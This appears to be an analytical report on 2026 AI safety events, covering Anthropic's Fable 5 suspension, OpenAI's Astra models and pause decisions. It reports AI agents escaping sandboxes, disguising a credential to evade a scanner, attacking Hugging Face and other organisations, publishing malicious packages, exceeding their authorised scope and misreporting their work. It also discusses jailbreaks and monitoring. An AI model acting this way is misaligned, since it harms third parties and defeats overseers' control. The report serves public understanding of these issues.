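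Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that really were dangerous, so it isn't an error rate. The effect also varied widely between users. A biologist would run into the classifiers constantly, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, while someone planning a holiday would probably never notice them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of affected biology questions comically broad at times.

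Anthropic had reason to worry about biology. In one test, its Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic planned another restriction, invisible to users, that would make Fable 5 less effective when they asked for help developing advanced language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that the company changed this policy after criticism and now openly hands such requests to Opus 4.8. The original plan was a mistake, even though Anthropic had described it in the system card, because a customer who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed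 or Anthropic had weakened it.

### The order of 12 June

The suspension began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of the computing that runs its models, that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Decoder, at least five other companies contacted senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the following morning. Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but failed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the formal order arrived at about 5:20 p.m. in Washington and that users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

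The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main demand, quoted in News Times (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before providing the models to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. The order therefore applied to a French programmer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

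Americans could legally have continued to use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

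The export control makes more sense as an attempt to keep the models away from foreign governments than as a response to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had no need to get past safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes worries about China, including the possibility that it would copy the model through distillation. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order was in tension with the administration's own programme to promote exports of American AI.

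### What each side says happened

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

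Digital Today adds that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making the wrong decision.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter was no more specific than the call, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public.

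Anthropic's later tests provide the most detailed public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's report included vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified and one case in which it had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak.

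But Anthropic chose and ran these tests, and it had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, but she had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Because Anthropic named the models it tested, Amazon or the government could at least repeat the comparison. The public has no similar way to check the National Security Agency's review.

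### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before the suspension and was then unavailable for nearly three weeks.

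Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that some users soon complained about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

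Anthropic also wrote that researchers from CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just restricted the model, so this would be a remarkable verdict on the old safeguards. However, this is Anthropic's account of the researchers' views.

Anthropic promised to give the US government more access before future releases. Officials will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic's staff available to help test both. Anthropic says the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch, so the June dispute arose despite early access.

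Anthropic made more specific promises about sharing information. It said it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share new safeguards so that officials could test them independently. It also promised to send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and to set aside computing power and staff for joint research.

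The government's terms were somewhat stricter than Anthropic's post suggested. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's agreement to report security risks and malicious activity, and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Commerce also reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic did not meet these obligations or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's post presented the arrangement as closer collaboration and did not mention that condition.

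Anthropic also proposed a common way of judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find or learn the technique

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have made the June dispute more precise but would not have settled it, because the two sides would still have had to agree on the evidence and on the score at which a company must withdraw a model.

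### Was the release premature or the order excessive?

Anthropic's own statements support the view that it released Fable 5 too early. It wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. AISI's brief test had already suggested that a universal jailbreak might be achievable, and Amazon found a narrower one within days. Anthropic then built a better classifier in less than three weeks, so the original could be improved. Amodei could have suspended Fable 5 voluntarily while his staff investigated, since a short suspension is easy to reverse.

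Anthropic replied that it had expected narrow jailbreaks and had said so at launch. All current models have them, and it argued that no company could release a new model if every jailbreak were grounds for a recall. The launch safeguards had several layers so that one failure would not expose the model's most dangerous abilities. On the available evidence, this worked, because the bypass exposed only abilities that weaker models also have.

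The government's procedure is harder to defend. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order had not had an interagency review and did not need one. Even if officials followed the law, customers around the world lost access to a product within hours because of evidence they could not examine. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, some for at least two weeks.

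Stratechery asks why Anthropic would fight a government for doing what the company had said governments should do. Anthropic answers that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and transparent process set out in law. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what a cautious company should do before such a process exists, when officials with access to secret information tell it that a model is dangerous.

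The order looks excessive if Anthropic's tests are accurate, and no public evidence contradicts them. But even if this jailbreak was harmless, that doesn't show Anthropic was ready to release the model. A more serious jailbreak in the first week would have made the company's confidence on 9 June look careless.

The suspension is also weak evidence of Anthropic's restraint, because the government forced it. The promises that followed may partly reflect commercial pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to list its shares and that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing. Anthropic and the administration had clashed earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance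 or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction soon afterwards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of the capabilities of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Checking a model before release is less disruptive than recalling it after customers have built products on it. The article still criticises the government's approach as ad hoc and argues that companies need to know in advance what standards they must meet.

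### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the two-version design for later models and gradually narrowed what the public version blocks.

| Public version | Released | Price per million tokens sent / produced | What Anthropic reported about blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Fewer than 5% of sessions affected |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | $10 / $50 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool |
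| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8 / $40 | About 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 overall, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

If the two cybersecurity figures measure roughly the same thing, for every 100 interventions under Fable 5 there would be 40 under 5.1 and 16 under 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

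Customers had pushed for this. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had also reduced interventions on harmless medical and elementary biology questions by 85% since Fable 5's launch, but it still sent requests about biological research to its weaker Opus models.

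Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer requests partly because Anthropic allowed more, not only because they made fewer mistakes. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that anyone could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. By then it evidently thought the real danger lay in the exploits. Less than three months earlier, the government had suspended Fable 5 after a report that consisted mostly of vulnerabilities the model had found. The change helps both defenders and attackers.

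Anthropic also widened access to Mythos, the less restricted version. It set up verification programmes through which security professionals and life scientists can apply to use Mythos models. It developed the life-science programme with the US government, and at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. With version 5.2, business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether customers have fixed them. This gives them some of the model's abilities for defensive work without access to the unrestricted model.

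Anthropic also revised its approach to requests about building AI. While training version 5.2, it limited the model's progress in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. Unlike the hidden restriction planned for Fable 5, this limit applies to everyone and doesn't depend on judging a user's request. It is also a sacrifice, since Anthropic could have used those skills in its own research.

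AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the 5.2 model before release. Anthropic also put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That would be a great improvement, but the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

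## GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made two seemingly contradictory decisions in September 2026. On the 3rd it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. On the 28th it dropped its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model overstepped its instructions and misreported what it had done. By then OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environments more than once, and in July some of them had attacked another company.

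### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had an early warning from a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes the company's internal trial of the model. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

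In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

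In another test, the model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

A safeguard that checks one action at a time can easily miss this kind of behaviour, because each step may look harmless. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous, since in one of the missed cases the model had tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing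 jobs.

OpenAI deserves some credit for this pause, because it had kept access narrow, noticed the problem and stopped. But it restored limited access several weeks before it told the public anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much worse failure had already happened when OpenAI published that account. In early July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to OpenAI's report, the agents found ways to reach the internet and shared them through an improvised message board. By 4 July they had caused an outage on an internal server, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges and removed exposed credentials. They later rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and the tests then resumed.

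Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests attacked Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says OpenAI did not name them.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the attack. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. It found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored their work.

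OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not used them in its own laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model could use tools.

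### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra was a different model, and OpenAI says it had no part in the attack. Its Preparedness Framework has a High level for hacking, which several earlier models had reached, and a Critical level above it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
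- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

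On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI planned to release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well at tasks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a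 well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

### Whether the release met OpenAI's own standard

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it says the rating requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release, and that these must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra's safeguards had to address both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

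OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, to prevent misuse. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Classifiers and account checks could still have blocked the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also withheld the most advanced hacking functions from ordinary users. A small group of testers got them first, and other defenders were to get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

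OpenAI based a test of the model's own conduct on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and left tempting weaknesses in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, and gave the public product a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions.

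Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards might stop customers' legitimate work by mistake, including tasks unrelated to security. If the safeguards are triggered while Astra is running inside a developer's own software, the task ends.

OpenAI said the release met the standard. Outsiders can't confirm this, because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold and OpenAI judged the release itself. It had also reached that conclusion by 1 September, while a new round of red teaming was, by its own description, still under way. The rollout began two days later with a limited group of organisations, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get the model over the following days.

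The requirement for safeguards during development is even harder to meet, because a company finds out that a model is Critical only after building it. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of reaching its preliminary conclusion, but the model had presumably been very capable for some time before. The company was also changing its rules while applying them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. There were good reasons to do so after July, but the rewrite made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a fixed standard.

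### What the British tests found

The most important outside evidence came on 28 September from AISI, the British government's institute, which had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. AISI stressed that no real system was attacked, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

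The 29.2% figure shows what Astra might do if its safeguards failed or somebody got past them. It doesn't estimate how often the public version would attack someone, because customers use the model with the classifiers on, and OpenAI's monitor may stop some attacks that the classifiers miss. The test also doesn't show how many of these attacks the safeguards would have caught. The result is more directly relevant to testers and defenders who use Astra with looser restrictions.

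This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra never went after the tempting targets. One possible explanation is that AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. If two models each attempted an attack in 30 runs out of 100, the weaker one might succeed in 6 and the stronger one in 29. The tests also used different targets and instructions. Even if Astra was no more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be more dangerous because more of its attempts would succeed. OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model was therefore true in OpenAI's own tests but much too reassuring as a general claim.

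### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it also used outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe. According to the *Journal*, it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

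GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said there was a trade-off, because a model that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to push through restrictions. OpenAI had seen the same trade-off in its long-running model before July.

This helps to explain why OpenAI released one model and shelved the next. The Critical rating measures what a model can do, and a company can partly manage that risk by limiting who can use the dangerous functions. Limiting access helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. If the model also misreports its actions, the customer may not find out.

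OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from a regulator. Jain explained the decision publicly, but neither *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) nor Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says who made the final decision. The reports also give no scores, so it isn't clear how far the model fell short.

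Experts mostly welcomed the decision but wanted more than a company's assurances. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" but said such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought talk of slowing down was a distraction and that governments should set enforceable limits.

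### What OpenAI sold instead

On 29 September, the day after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model that its list of releases describes as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price per token. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI therefore gave up an upgrade to its most expensive model, which probably hurt the company, but much less than having nothing to sell would have.

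The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had said it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Barez had warned that this kind of training might improve a model's results on the tests it failed without removing the underlying fault, so he wanted evidence that any improvement held up beyond those tests.

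The system card for GPT-6.2 suggests he was right to worry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often omit obstacles from reports on their work. In early tests they also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

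Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps the problem was milder in GPT-6.2, or the new safeguards made up for it. But OpenAI did not say in September how honest a model had to be, so the public can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met that standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

OpenAI was stricter about hacking. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical. On recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made a sacrifice by tightening the default limits, because security researchers are paying customers too. Infobae reports that the limits make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

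### The September pause and the new rules

On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate research model that was supposed to be working offline during training used a fault in the network settings to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. A month earlier, in August, the company had said that after a highest-priority alert, its teams should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, OpenAI missed its target by about two hours.

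OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, but did not say so publicly until 23 October.

| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | Reason | How long | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-running model | Escapes from its sandbox | Length not given; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | 18 August |
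| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Escape of 20 September | 11 days | 25 September (the pause), 23 October (the restart) |

During the September pause, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the live internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule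 out a more difficult route.

Since August, OpenAI has monitored all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power these models use to produce their output, so the overhead is well below 20% of the company's total computing. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

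By November this had become a firmer internal rule. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A new system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, no job can get output from a model. The system is well engineered and would have helped on 20 September once somebody had decided to stop the run, but it doesn't speed up that decision, which may have been the slow part that day.

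Outsiders have checked some of this work. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

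The four outside evaluators that OpenAI signed in November should be able to look more closely. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

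On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of that promise. The terms are still much better than the brief visits and ordinary user accounts that outside testers have usually had.

### Whether restraint after an incident counts as caution

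Most of OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed something going wrong. The clearest missed opportunity was in early July. Agents had already found ways onto the internet and shared them, and OpenAI had learned from the long-running model that its sandboxes could fail. It repaired the server and continued the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days after OpenAI had opened the security incident. A more cautious company would probably have stopped the tests until it understood how the agents were cooperating.

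The later pauses are better described as a responsible reaction. They were costly, and OpenAI could have done less, but the Hugging Face attack was public and the company had little choice but to be seen to act. Engadget lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at Australia's public health insurance system, and reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Under such pressure, even a company with little interest in safety might have paused.

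However, an incident can also teach a company something new, and the company can then be judged by whether the lesson lasts. OpenAI turned the Hugging Face attack into a test, extended its monitoring and gave up computing power to run it. It kept these changes after training restarted. The alert on 20 September came from OpenAI's own monitoring and led to a broader pause than the one in August, although the model should not have been able to get out.

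OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of caution in this sequence. The model had caused no known incident, and OpenAI says it was not the one that escaped on 20 September. The company found the problem in its own tests and dropped the release before customers could be harmed. Public pressure and the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol made the decision easier but don't fully explain it, because OpenAI could have released the model with a warning in its system card. It did roughly that with GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, which makes the September decision look less like a settled standard.

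## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in writing that it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 but still delayed a major training run that November.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous germs with stricter precautions. The Claude models of the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. The policy required much stronger protection against theft and misuse for those models.

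Anthropic said it would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If its models reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay release. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because an ordinary competitor was pulling ahead.

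In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. But the protections were ready in time, and the policy is not publicly known to have forced Anthropic to stop training.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing "roadmaps" of planned safety work and regular reports on risk.

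Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, powerful models arrive at about the same time, but from less careful companies. A commenter replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, illustrated this argument with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with anyone else in the lead, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

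Those numbers are guesses, and the argument assumes that a halt by Anthropic would not change what its rivals do. A halt might put pressure on them and on governments, but nobody knows how much.

Critics argue that a promise constrains a company only when keeping it would hurt the business. In 2023 the promise demanded little of Anthropic, because none of its models was near the next level. It helped build the company's reputation for caution, and Anthropic removed it once competition meant that a pause would hurt. The new condition may hardly ever apply, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic would never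 have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

The critics are right that the promise didn't bind Anthropic, since the company could delete it. But that doesn't mean Anthropic never holds back. Tech Trenches also reports Amodei's claim that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which probably lost it much of a several-month lead. If the claim is true, Anthropic began withholding its best model in the same month it gave up the promise.

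### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It declined to name the organisations, KTVU reports. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

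*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this even after it found evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning" and said the model was also willing to take harmful actions to finish its task.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AISI.

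Anthropic also built a system that watches a model as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April, before the disclosure, so Anthropic was not responding only to bad publicity.

Still, this pause followed a failure, as most of OpenAI's pauses did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and said serious preventive controls seemed to be missing.

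### The September essay

By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and on 12 September he published an essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

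Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Studying the risks of those weak models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

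He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

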